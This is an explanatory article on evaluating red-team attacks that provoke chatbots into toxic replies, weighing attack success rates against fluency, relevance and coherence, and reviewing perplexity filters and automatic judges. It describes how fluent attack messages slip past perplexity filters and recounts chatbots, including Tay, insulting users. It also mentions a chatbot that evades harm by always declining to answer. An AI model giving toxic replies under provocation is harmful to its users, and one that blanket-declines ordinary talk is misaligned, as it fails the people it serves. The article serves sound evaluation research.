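# Measuring provoked toxicity in chatbots: how evaluations weigh attack success against conversational quality

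## What is tested when someone tries to provoke a chatbot?

Developers train chatbots on very large collections of human text, some of it abusive, and a chatbot that is polite to nearly everyone may still answer certain messages with an insult or a slur. To find those messages, researchers talk to the chatbot, or have a program talk to it, try to provoke a toxic reply, and count how often they get one. This is a form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults.

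A count of successful attacks is hard to interpret without a record of the provocations. Making a chatbot swear with a string of random-looking words is a different finding from making it swear with an ordinary complaint. A good test therefore measures both how often the attack works and whether the attack and the conversation around it still read like normal talk.

### One test from beginning to end

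A conversation consists of turns, each a single message from one side. The conversation history is all the turns before the one being judged. The target chatbot is the system being tested, the attacker is the person or program trying to provoke it, and the attack message is the turn in which the attacker makes the attempt.

In an invented example, an attacker asks the target chatbot why a sourdough starter has stopped rising. The chatbot asks how warm the kitchen is, the attacker says it is cold, and the chatbot suggests a shelf near the oven. After these four harmless turns, the attacker sends the attack message, a bitter remark about neighbours who boast about their bread that invites the chatbot to join in. A good reply would sympathise and return to the starter, but the chatbot insults the neighbours at some length.

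A judge then decides whether that reply is toxic. The judge may be a person, a language model with written instructions, or a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for rude, hateful or abusive content. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a reply and the message that prompted it and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Classifiers usually return a score between 0 and 1, so the tester also has to pick a threshold, the score at which a reply starts to count as toxic. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) uses 0.5. If our tester does the same and the classifier gives the insult 0.83, the attack has succeeded. Human raters then read the conversation and find that the attack message is in good English and follows naturally enough from the talk about bread. The tester records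 both the attack's success and the raters' assessment.

One conversation proves little, so the tester runs many and computes the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacked conversations in which the judge finds a toxic reply ÷ all attacked conversations

Fourteen toxic replies in 100 attacked conversations give an attack success rate of 14%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate similarly for red teaming in general, as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Some papers on toxicity call this rate "attack effectiveness".

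A judge shown only the chatbot's reply can miss harm that depends on the message before it. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that a simple expression of agreement is harmless on its own but harmful as the answer to a hateful statement. If a chatbot warmly agreed with a vicious remark about the neighbours, a classifier given only the reply would probably not flag it.

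### Toxicity, fluency, relevance and coherence

A working definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a classifier that researchers have used very widely. Its public description, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Critics of this definition include Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who doubt in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that toxic comments reliably drive people away. The insult to the neighbours still clearly fits the definition.

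Terms for conversational quality are used less consistently. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, reviewed 20 papers on chat systems and found 21 differently worded qualities that human raters had to score, 11 of which appeared in a single paper. Many were the same quality under different names. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 papers and found that nearly half of those using "fluency" used it to mean grammatical correctness or naturalness. About half of the uses of "coherence" also meant something else, such as relevance or consistency. Two papers that both report good coherence may therefore have measured different things, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing them.

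Fluency here means how natural and well-formed the language of a single message is. Relevance is how well a message fits the turns before it. Finch and Choi describe a relevant response as one that is on-topic with the immediate history. Coherence is how well the turns fit together across the whole conversation. Liang and Li distinguish "local" coherence, which they consider identical to relevance, from "global" coherence, a property of the entire dialogue. Using the word only in the global sense avoids measuring relevance twice, but not everyone does this. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), which presents an automatic metric for machine-written text, defines coherence in dialogue as how far a response meaningfully continues what came before, and acknowledges that this overlaps with relevance.

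In the sourdough conversation, an attacker's message could be fluent but irrelevant, such as "The ferry to Bergen leaves at nine on Sundays", or relevant but not fluent, such as "Starter grey now smell flour old maybe why". The conversation can also be incoherent even when every message is fluent and relevant. For example, the attacker might say early on that this is a first attempt at baking, then contradict this six turns later by mentioning ten years of running a bakery when the chatbot asks about ovens.

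### Why a high success rate is not enough

Some of the most reliable attacks on language models have been strings of words and fragments that no person would write, and an operator can often block these with a filter. The standard filter uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a given language model. Gibberish has high perplexity, so the filter can reject any message above a set limit. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of such a filter on a related problem, hostile instructions hidden in emails that an assistant retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. If a chatbot's operator uses a similar filter, a 60% success rate achieved with gibberish could fall to almost nothing in practice, while a 15% rate achieved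 with ordinary sentences would change little.

A filter may block code, web addresses and mathematics along with gibberish attacks, because they also have high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports an early trial in which about one in ten ordinary prompts set off the filter. Attack strings tuned to be less surprising almost always got past the simple version, but only 20% got past a stricter one that checks the text in segments. An operator who finds the rate of false alarms unacceptable may run no filter at all, so gibberish attacks shouldn't be dismissed entirely.

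Voice assistants are a separate case because the chatbot receives its input from a speech recogniser. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) argues that nonsense strings cannot succeed there because the recogniser's output has to conform to human language. Attacks written in plain sentences already meet that requirement.

To my mind the strongest reason for caring about quality has nothing to do with attackers.

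People can provoke a toxic reply by accident, using ordinary sentences. Si and colleagues fed two small chatbots large samples of comments from Reddit and from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for abuse, and sorted the exchanges by whether the comment, the reply, or both were toxic. Non-toxic comments drew toxic replies in roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of the Reddit exchanges. In the 4chan exchanges, they did so 2.7% of the time for one chatbot and 5.2% for the other. These chatbots are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about present systems, but they do show that a comment need not be toxic to provoke a toxic reply.

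Evidence from more recent use is less direct. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations contain a toxic chatbot reply and 6.8% to 9.7% contain toxic content from the user, depending on which of two detectors is used. Those figures do not separate provoked replies from unprovoked ones, or from the detectors' false alarms. Open rudeness is common, though. A report covered by Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, found that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. A developer would learn very little from a test built on gibberish about how the chatbot treats these people.

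### Why good quality is not enough either

A tester who measured only quality would make the opposite mistake. The sourdough conversation without its fifth turn would score very well on fluency, relevance and coherence, but the tester would learn nothing about toxicity from it, because nobody tried to provoke the chatbot. The conversational quality of an attack is worth measuring only if the attack sometimes works.

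The two measures can also conflict. In the 4chan exchanges of the smaller chatbot that Si and colleagues tested, about 11% of toxic comments drew a toxic reply, against about 7% of non-toxic ones. Non-toxic comments were so much more common that they still drew more toxic replies in total (5.2% of all exchanges against 3.2%). An attacker who gives up open abuse to blend in may therefore lose some success, and a tester needs both measures to see this trade-off.

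The quality of the chatbot's replies also matters. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) note that a chatbot that always says it does not know how to respond is inoffensive but far from engaging. Such a chatbot would rank first if an evaluation counted only toxic replies.

Few researchers report both attack success and text quality. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 gave an attack success rate and 9 evaluated text quality.

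### From Tay to attacks that fit the conversation

The best-known early case was accidental. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and shut it down after it began posting offensive messages. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Researchers then began to provoke systems deliberately. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used an automatic search to find short sequences that made the language model GPT-2 produce racist text whatever the user wrote. The sequences were easy to find but read as nonsense. In 2020 Xu and colleagues instead hired people to converse naturally with a chatbot while goading it, which produced realistic provocations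 but took a great deal of human labour. Mehrabi and colleagues (2022) wanted attacks that were as easy to produce as the automatic ones and as natural as the hired workers', so they had to measure both whether an attack worked and whether it fit the conversation.

### Provoked toxicity and harmful requests

In most red teaming today, the attacker asks for something the chatbot ought to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon, and succeeds if the chatbot supplies it. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most studies of jailbreaking, or getting round a chatbot's safeguards, equate safety with refusing harmful prompts. A test of provoked toxicity instead measures how the chatbot speaks, and it may contain no request to refuse. The attacker in the sourdough case, for example, asks for nothing forbidden.

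A judge designed for one kind of test can give wrong results in the other. In 14 of the 76 papers reviewed by Wan and colleagues, an attack counted as successful if the reply contained no stock phrases of refusal. Applied to the sourdough conversation, that method would score a kind, sensible reply about the neighbours as a successful attack, since the chatbot had no reason to refuse, and a refusal full of insults as a failed one. Wan and colleagues also describe a model that, asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered car and added that it was false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, though nothing in the reply is toxic. Attack success rates from a jailbreaking paper and a toxicity paper are therefore not comparable, even when both concern the same chatbot.

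*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a benchmark for languages spoken in Singapore, gives a model a hateful statement from one speaker and has it write the other speaker's answer. The model passes if the answer is not toxic, whether it declines to go along or tries to change the speaker's mind. Each test is a single exchange, so a chatbot could do well on it and still become toxic in the middle of a long, friendly conversation.

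## How did the 2022 study of inconspicuous attacks measure quality and toxicity together?

Mehrabi and colleagues called their 2022 attacks "imperceptible", meaning that the attack messages fit the conversation in fluency, relevance and coherence. To support that claim, they measured these qualities and the toxicity of the replies in the same conversations. Their experiment was small and its target chatbot is long obsolete, but they faced most of the problems that a tester is likely to face.

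### Two copies of the same chatbot

The attacker and the target chatbot were both copies of the small version of DialoGPT, a chatbot model from 2020. The researchers ran 100 conversations of ten turns each. Fifty began with a sentence from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations on neutral topics, and fifty with a sentence from a collection of Reddit discussions on more sensitive topics.

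The attack message came on the third turn, when the conversation history held only the opening, one message from the attacker and one reply. The attack message therefore had very little context to match. Staying relevant and consistent after twenty turns would be harder.

The researchers compared attacks that produce three kinds of text. The first is nonsense of the kind that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019. The second is half-fluent text with no particular connection to the conversation. The third is a message that a dialogue model writes as a turn in the conversation, which they tested in versions with high, medium and low toxicity.

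Three classifiers scored the replies for toxicity: Perspective API, the open-source Toxic-bert, and the safety classifier that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. The threshold was 0.5 for Perspective API and the developers' default for the other two.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also rated 100 conversations for each of three attacks: the nonsense, the half-fluent text and the high-toxicity dialogue messages. They scored the fluency of the attack message, its relevance to the earlier turns and the coherence of the whole conversation, each as 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good). They also marked the reply to the attack as toxic or not. Three workers rated each conversation, which gave 900 sets of ratings.

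### The quality scores

The only automatic measure of quality was perplexity, computed with the language model GPT-2. Mean perplexity was about 10 million for the nonsense attack messages, 10,000 for the half-fluent ones and 160 for the high-toxicity dialogue messages, compared with about 39 for conversations with no attack.

These gaps are so large that a perplexity filter could probably stop most of the nonsense and let most of the dialogue messages through. The means can't confirm this, because a few extreme messages can raise a mean enormously. Mehrabi and colleagues give the figure of 39 for "unaltered" conversations and do not specify whether they scored each message separately. Words usually become easier to predict as the text before them gets longer, so if they scored longer stretches, 39 is too low a benchmark for a single message. If 39 is a fair benchmark, the dialogue messages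 had about four times the perplexity of ordinary DialoGPT conversation under GPT-2.

The attacks ranked in a similar order when people rated them. The dialogue messages had the highest average scores for fluency, relevance and coherence, and their fluency was mostly rated moderate to good. The nonsense scored very poorly on all three. The averages appear only as lines on a chart, so readers can't tell exactly how large the differences are.

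Raters agreed moderately well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0.44 for the coherence of the nonsense conversations to 0.59 for the relevance of the dialogue messages. For the toxicity of the replies, it was between 0.53 and 0.58. This is enough agreement to rank three attacks by their average scores, but judgments of any single conversation would be unreliable.

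The study relies entirely on these workers to measure relevance and coherence. The researchers argue that a message should be relevant to the conversation if a dialogue model writes it with the history in view, but this is a reason to expect relevance, not a measurement of it. Anyone repeating the comparison on another chatbot would have to pay for new ratings.

A more serious problem is that the workers rated no conversations without an attack. The coherence score covers the whole conversation, including the target chatbot's turns, and the small DialoGPT may well wander off the subject without being attacked. If a conversation scored 2 for coherence, we can't tell whether the attack lowered the score or DialoGPT normally converses at that level.

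### About one reply in five was toxic

The study's main result is that workers judged roughly 20% of the replies toxic, with similar rates for all three attacks they rated. The dialogue messages read far better than the nonsense ones and seem about as effective, although 100 conversations per attack are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Of the three classifiers, Toxic-bert was the least sensitive and the safety classifier the most. In the charts that separate neutral from sensitive openings, the scale runs to 40% for the safety classifier, 16% for Perspective API and 12% for Toxic-bert.

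The most effective attack also depended on the classifier. Toxic-bert and Perspective API ranked the half-fluent text and the high-toxicity dialogue messages highest, while the safety classifier ranked the nonsense highest. Mehrabi and colleagues found that Perspective API agreed most closely with people, which is some reason to trust its ranking over the others. They do not explain why the classifiers disagreed. Nonsense might draw odd replies that a sensitive classifier flags by mistake, or the safety classifier might be catching real abuse that the other two miss.

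The attacks worked as well after openings on neutral subjects as after sensitive ones, and sometimes better. The researchers also talked to DialoGPT themselves and provoked toxic replies in 10% of cases, but they don't give the number of attempts.

### Did the attacks only fool the classifiers?

The attacker used toxicity classifiers when choosing each message, and the same classifiers then classified the replies, which could introduce errors. For example, if a classifier wrongly labels a harmless word as abusive, the attacker could come to favour messages containing that word, the target chatbot could repeat it, and the classifier would count a harmless reply as a success.

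To check for this, the researchers let the attacker consult only one classifier and scored the replies with the others. When the attacker used only Toxic-bert, the success rates according to Perspective API and the safety classifier were comparable to those when it used all three. The mean toxicity of the replies, as scored by Perspective API, also changed little, from 0.21 with all three classifiers to 0.19 with Toxic-bert alone and 0.20 with the safety classifier alone. The researchers concluded that the replies really were toxic. This check would be weak by itself because classifiers can make the same mistakes, but the workers' figure of 20% supports the conclusion.

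A similar check gave much worse results in later work. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) attacked a version of Google's language model LaMDA with several automatic methods, each producing 200 short messages. They measured the share of messages that were both successful and different from one another. For their basic method, this share was 71% with the classifier used in developing the attack, but 33% with a larger, independent one. It fell to 12% when the independent classifier scored the reply without the attack message. Much of the apparent success came from the attack message itself, which made the classifier more likely to label an innocuous reply unsafe. The 2022 scores were reassuringly stable by comparison.

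### Fluent attacks and innocent-looking attacks

An attack can fit a conversation well and still be obvious to any reader. In the sourdough conversation, the attacker could respond to the chatbot's advice with abuse about the neighbours' bread. The message would be fluent, and it would be relevant if the neighbours had already come up. A perplexity filter would let it through, but a toxicity classifier on incoming messages would probably stop it.

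The best dialogue messages in the 2022 study were of this type. Perspective API gave the high-toxicity version a mean score of 0.61, above the study's own toxicity threshold of 0.5. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title therefore overstates how well its strongest attack is hidden, since the attack is easy to detect by its content, though hard to detect by its language.

The table shows the quality and toxicity figures side by side. Labels in brackets are the paper's own, and a dash means its text gives no figure.

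| Text of the attack message | Mean perplexity | Mean toxicity of attack message | Mean toxicity of reply | Did workers rate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense (UAT) | about 10 million | – | – | yes |
| Half-fluent (UAT-LM) | about 10,000 | – | – | yes |
| Dialogue message, high toxicity (UTSC-1) | about 160 | 0.61 | 0.21 | yes |
| Dialogue message, medium toxicity (UTSC-2) | – | 0.39 | 0.15 | no |
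| Dialogue message, low toxicity (UTSC-3) | – | 0.10 | 0.11 | no |
| No attack | about 39 | – | – | no |

The toxicity columns hold average classifier scores, so the 0.21 does not mean that 21% of replies were toxic, and its closeness to the workers' 20% is a coincidence. The scores do show that more toxic attack messages drew more toxic replies, as Xu and colleagues had already found with human attackers. A caption in the paper's appendix reverses the two versions, describing the low-toxicity attack as toxic and the high-toxicity one as non-toxic.

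The low-toxicity messages come closest to what most people would call an imperceptible attack. They were the least effective of all, but apparently not harmless. The attack messages scored at most 0.45 and the replies at most 0.64, so at least one message below the threshold drew a reply above it. In a variant where the attacker consulted only Perspective API, the attack messages scored at most 0.14 and the highest reply again scored 0.64.

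These are also the messages with the least evidence about quality, because the workers never rated them and the paper gives no perplexity for them. They may be as fluent as the high-toxicity version, since a dialogue model wrote both.

Wichers and colleagues scored coherence and toxicity separately. Two of the researchers rated 50 messages from each method on a scale of 1 to 5 for each property. Because each message had no conversation history, "coherence" here amounts to fluency. Messages from the basic method averaged 1.73 for coherence and 3.16 for toxicity. A version that favoured natural wording, much as the half-fluent attack of 2022 did, scored higher on both, with 2.29 for coherence and 4.13 for toxicity.

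An older method in the same comparison had perfect scores for both coherence (5.00) and toxicity (1.00), so a message can be both fluent and innocent-looking. But the independent classifier, given both the message and the reply, counted only 11% of the older method's messages as distinct successes, compared with 86% for the version with more natural wording.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models*, created attack messages by altering messages from existing dialogues, with the explicit requirement that the alterations add no malevolence, a category that covers offensive and objectionable content. On one of their two datasets, the altered messages were about as fluent as the originals, with a log perplexity of 5.79 against 5.83, but their malevolence score rose by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore seems much easier to keep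 an attack fluent than to avoid adding malevolence. When the attacker could make up to 18 attempts, it succeeded with 95% of the messages, but the average rise in malevolence was then 0.55 and the text was also less fluent.

### The missing baseline

If 20% of replies are toxic after an attack, some of them might have been toxic without one. Mehrabi and colleagues include a bar for conversations with no attack in their charts, but they never give its value or discuss it in the text, so readers have no stated baseline to subtract from the success rate.

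The experiment by Ren and colleagues gives a rough idea of the baseline, because their target chatbot was also DialoGPT. When they sent it unaltered messages, about 9% of its replies were malevolent on each dataset. If the 2022 target chatbot behaved similarly, nearly half of its toxic replies would have occurred without the attack. That estimate could easily be wrong, because malevolence is not the same category as toxicity, the conversations were different, and some of the unaltered messages were malevolent.

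The 2022 paper argues that even a success rate of 10% to 20% is a major risk for a chatbot that talks to very large numbers of people. This is hard to dispute as a claim about toxic replies, but how much of the risk is due to attacks depends on the missing number, which is how often the chatbot gives toxic replies without being attacked. If it insults one person in ten unprovoked, that is a more urgent problem for its developers than the attacks are.

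The 20% also comes from a single round of 100 conversations with one small model, so it is unclear how much the rate would vary if the experiment were repeated. The attacker was another copy of that model, so its messages were in a style the target chatbot was itself likely to produce, which differs from how people write.

An attack that works against one chatbot may not work as well against others. Ren and colleagues developed their attack on DialoGPT, where it raised the rate of malevolent replies from 9% to 28%, counting duplicate attack messages only once. They then tried it on two larger chatbots from 2023. The rate rose from 10.4% to 14.6% on Alpaca and from 13.0% to 14.4% on Vicuna. The effect on DialoGPT was a poor guide to the effect on these chatbots, though an attack developed directly against them might have done better.

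The paper also doesn't report how often a relevant attack message drew a toxic reply. It could easily have done so, because the same workers judged quality and toxicity in the same conversations, but it gives the two results separately. Suppose that 80 of 100 attack messages were at least moderately relevant and that 20 of the replies were toxic. Anywhere from 0 to 20 conversations could have had both. If none did, every successful attack would have used a message that didn't fit the conversation, and the claim that the attack is imperceptible would fail. That is unlikely here, given how well the dialogue messages scored, but the published figures can't rule it out without the workers' individual answers.

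### What later researchers did with the idea

The most direct successor is the work of Wichers and colleagues, which shares an author, Ahmad Beirami, with the 2022 paper. They describe the earlier study as an improvement on nonsense attacks and favour natural text in a similar way. However, no conversation precedes their attack messages, so their work does not measure relevance to the history or coherence across turns, the qualities that set the 2022 study apart.

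Other researchers, including Ren and colleagues, arrived at the same problem without citing the study. So did Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), whose *ASTPrompter* starts from the same collection of Reddit discussions and fills two of the gaps in the earlier design. It removes openings that a classifier labels unsafe, so the opening is less likely to be the cause of a bad reply. It also includes a baseline in which an ordinary language model, not trained as an attacker, writes the attacker's turns.

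The main target was Llama-3.1 8B, a language model that had not been further trained to act as a polite assistant. It gave unsafe replies 2.6% of the time with the baseline and 39.0% with the trained attacker, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the unsafe replies. The attack messages were only slightly harder for the target model to predict, with a mean log perplexity of 3.67 against 3.07. The 39% is not comparable with the 20% from 2022, because "unsafe" here covers every category in the classifier Llama Guard 3, many of which have nothing to do with rudeness or hate.

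Hardy and colleagues used no human raters, so it is unknown how natural their attack messages would seem to a person. They caution that perplexity measures how likely the target model is to produce a text, not how fluent the text is. In their results, human-written attack messages scored worse on perplexity than the untrained model's text. They also report that many of their attack messages contained stereotypes, sexual content or politically polarising material. A filter for improbable text would be unlikely to stop these messages, but a human moderator would probably notice many of them.

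## What can automatic scores say about fluency, coherence and relevance?

Perplexity, the only automatic quality score in the 2022 study, was not designed to measure relevance or coherence. Testers now have several other scores, including ratings by language models. These scores make it affordable to assess thousands of conversations, but they match human ratings much better in some settings than in others.

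### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how probable the tokens of a message were:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes perplexity as the number of equally probable tokens that could follow. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had 8 equally likely options at each step.

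Suppose a message has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their logarithms average −2.07, so the perplexity is exp(2.07), or about 8. If the last token instead has a probability of one in a hundred million, the average falls to −5.93 and the perplexity rises to about 376.

One odd token has raised the score almost fiftyfold. The effect is much weaker in a long message. If 39 tokens were as predictable as those in the first example and the fortieth had a probability of one in a hundred million, the perplexity would be about 12. This is why a filter that checks text in short segments can catch strings that a filter scoring the whole message misses.

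### What else changes the score

Perplexity varies a great deal even among well-written texts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, two sentences scored 77 and 188 separately but 61 together. Chat messages are usually short, so a tester who compares the perplexity of one-line attack messages with that of long replies is partly comparing their lengths.

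Removing only the final punctuation mark from each passage raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280. People often leave out the last full stop when they chat, so perplexity can make natural typing seem less fluent than edited prose.

The mean is also a poor summary of these scores. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 412 for their main set of passages and a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few passages had enormous scores. If 99 attack messages score 40 and one scores a million, the mean is about 10,000 but the median is still 40. The mean of 10,000 for half-fluent attacks in 2022 could in principle have come from such a set, so testers should report the median and the spread.

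Repetition makes text worse but lowers its perplexity. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of every passage twelve times, mean perplexity fell from 412 to below 5. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in text from models steered toward a topic or away from toxic language. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did. The ratio would probably help less with chat, since many ten-word messages repeat no words.

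Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a model of a common type predicts some sequence confidently and correctly, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. They were studying how to choose between models, not how to grade messages, but their proof is another reason not to treat a low score as a guarantee.

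A perplexity figure also means little unless the tester names the model that computed it. Models learn from different data and split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 40 from GPT-2 is not equivalent to 40 from a newer model. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model for scoring because their interventions had changed the tested models' predictions.

The tester must also decide whether to give the scoring model the conversation history or only the message being scored. Given the history, the model assigns a lower probability to an off-topic remark about the ferry to Bergen, so the score reflects some relevance as well as fluency.

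### Why perplexity separates so little now

In 2022, perplexity easily separated nonsense attacks from dialogue messages because nearly every token in the nonsense was improbable. A language model writing an attack mostly picks probable words, however hostile or manipulative the message is. The log perplexities that Hardy and colleagues reported in 2024 convert to perplexities of about 39 for the trained attacker and 22 for the ordinary model. That gap is tiny compared with the perplexities of the nonsense attacks, which were in the millions.

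Gaps of this size can arise without any attack. *Look It Up* (2026) tests a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer creates by steering a model away from its most probable words. The watermark raised median perplexity from 4.2 to 9.6. A twofold difference in perplexity between attack messages and ordinary ones may therefore reflect only how the generator picks its words.

Researchers disagree about whether high or low perplexity is better. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, had six language models write counselling conversations and counted higher perplexity as better because it indicates less formulaic phrasing. Each model's average was between 7 and 17. Hardy and colleagues wanted low perplexity, although their human-written attack messages had higher perplexity than a machine's.

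Perplexity can still pick out gibberish, but it is a weak guide to which of two readable messages a person would find more natural.

### Scores for relevance and coherence

The oldest automatic scores compare a chatbot's reply with one that a person wrote at the same point in the conversation. BLEU measures how many of the chatbot reply's short word sequences also occur in the human one, and ROUGE measures how much of the human reply reappears in the chatbot's. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) shows that these comparisons can fail badly. A reply that matched the human one except for starting with "No" instead of "Yes" had a BLEU score of 89 out of 100, while a good paraphrase scored 3. In the same paper, the average correlations between overlap scores and two people's ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

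Word overlap is especially unsuitable for scoring attack messages. After the chatbot suggests a shelf near the oven, a person might reply "Thanks, I'll try that". An attacker's complaint about boastful neighbours could be just as natural but share no words with that reply.

Embedding similarity can rate two texts as similar even when they use different words. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Two texts with the same embedding score 1. Macocco and colleagues compared each text with its prompt this way, as a rough measure of whether the text followed the instruction.

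However, a good reply need not resemble the message it answers. If the attacker repeated the chatbot's advice word for word, the similarity would be the maximum of 1. Averaging the similarity of neighbouring turns gives a score for the whole conversation, but a repetitive conversation would score very highly. Macocco and colleagues use high similarity among a model's outputs as a sign of monotony.

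Another approach is to train a model to recognise a fitting next turn. The good examples are real conversations, and the bad ones are the same histories followed by turns from other conversations. The trained model can then score a reply without a human reply for comparison. But a randomly chosen turn is usually on another subject, so the model can learn to separate good from bad by topic alone. It might then miss the contradiction when a home baker claims to be a beginner and later mentions ten years of running a bakery, because both messages are about bread.

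### Language models as judges of quality

A tester can also ask a language model to rate a conversation on a scale, using a definition of the quality being measured. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to rate conversations between coding assistants and a simulated user. An assistant scored 3 for coherence if each of its turns followed from the earlier ones and together they moved the conversation toward solving the problem. It scored 2 if it met one of these conditions and 1 if it met neither. The first condition amounts to relevance, so this rating combines two qualities.

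Researchers check such ratings by comparing them with people's. King and Flanigan did this for 360 conversations. Meng and colleagues had two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rate 120 of their counselling conversations, and Zhang and Traum had two people rate three possible replies in each of 20 dialogues. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two LLM judges with experts on news summaries, which are not conversations, but the same question about fluency applies to them.

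| Study | Texts that people rated | Quality | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | 360 conversations | Naturalness | kappa 0.70 |
| King and Flanigan | 360 conversations | Coherence | kappa 0.51 |
| Meng and colleagues | 120 conversations | Naturalness | correlation 0.01 and 0.17 (two judges) |
| Meng and colleagues | 120 conversations | Coherence | correlation 0.10 and 0.13 (two judges) |
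| Zhang and Traum | 60 replies in 20 dialogues | Overall quality | correlation 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Macocco and colleagues | about 1,200 short texts | Fluency | kappa 0.62 |
| Haldar and colleagues | 320 summaries | Coherence | alpha 0.50 and 0.59 (two judges) |
| Haldar and colleagues | 320 summaries | Fluency | alpha −0.42 and −0.11 (two judges) |

Alpha and kappa are both 0 when agreement is at chance level and negative when it is worse than chance. A correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The three statistics are not interchangeable, but the range is still wide.

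The average correlations between judges and people are between 0.29 and 0.54 for ratings and between 0.29 and 0.65 for rankings, which doesn't support Zhang and Traum's description of them as "very high". The two people did not agree especially well with each other either (0.44 for ratings and 0.52 for rankings), so the judges may have done about as well as a third person would.

The negative results for fluency may be due to formatting. The summaries were all in lower case, and the scoring instructions asked for text without formatting problems, so the judges could have marked down nearly every summary for the same trivial fault. Alpha falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another, even if they rank the texts similarly. Crowd workers also had a negative alpha with the experts on fluency, at −0.39.

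Harshness probably doesn't fully explain why the judges disagreed with the experts. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the judges' internal activations, and these agreed with the experts on fluency at 0.56 and 0.60. The classifiers learned from expert ratings, but giving the judges' own scores the same advantage closed only part of the gap. The models apparently contained information about fluency that their ratings did not reflect. Anyone who uses a judge on chat should check for this problem, because many people type in lower case.

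### Why the results differ so much

Small samples explain some of the spread. A correlation of 0.5 from 20 conversations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77, which ranges from almost no relationship to a strong one.

Automatic scores are harder to check against human ratings when most ratings bunch at the top of the scale. *ES-MemEval* (2026), which tests emotional-support chatbots, found that a judge and human raters gave identical scores to 70% of one chatbot's sampled dialogues, with a kappa of 0.57. For another version they agreed on 86.7%, but kappa was only 0.19 because people had given nearly all of its dialogues high marks. If two raters each gave the top mark to a random 90% of conversations and a lower mark to the rest, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 86.7% would give a kappa of only about 0.26. Something similar may have happened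 in the counselling study, where one judge gave GPT-5-Nano's conversations an average of 4.93 out of 5 for coherence, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else.

A judge's reliability also depends on whether it has to rank systems or assess single conversations. King and Flanigan took pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently and checked whether the judge put the same one ahead. It did for all 42 pairs on naturalness and for 84.3% of 51 pairs on coherence, even though its kappa for coherence was only 0.51. Errors on individual conversations partly cancel out when the tester averages scores over 30 conversations. The test leaves out pairs that people found hard to separate, which are presumably the hardest for a judge too.

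Like the human raters of 2022, a judge with a kappa of 0.51 may therefore be good enough to compare attacks, but not to count the conversations that were both coherent and toxic.

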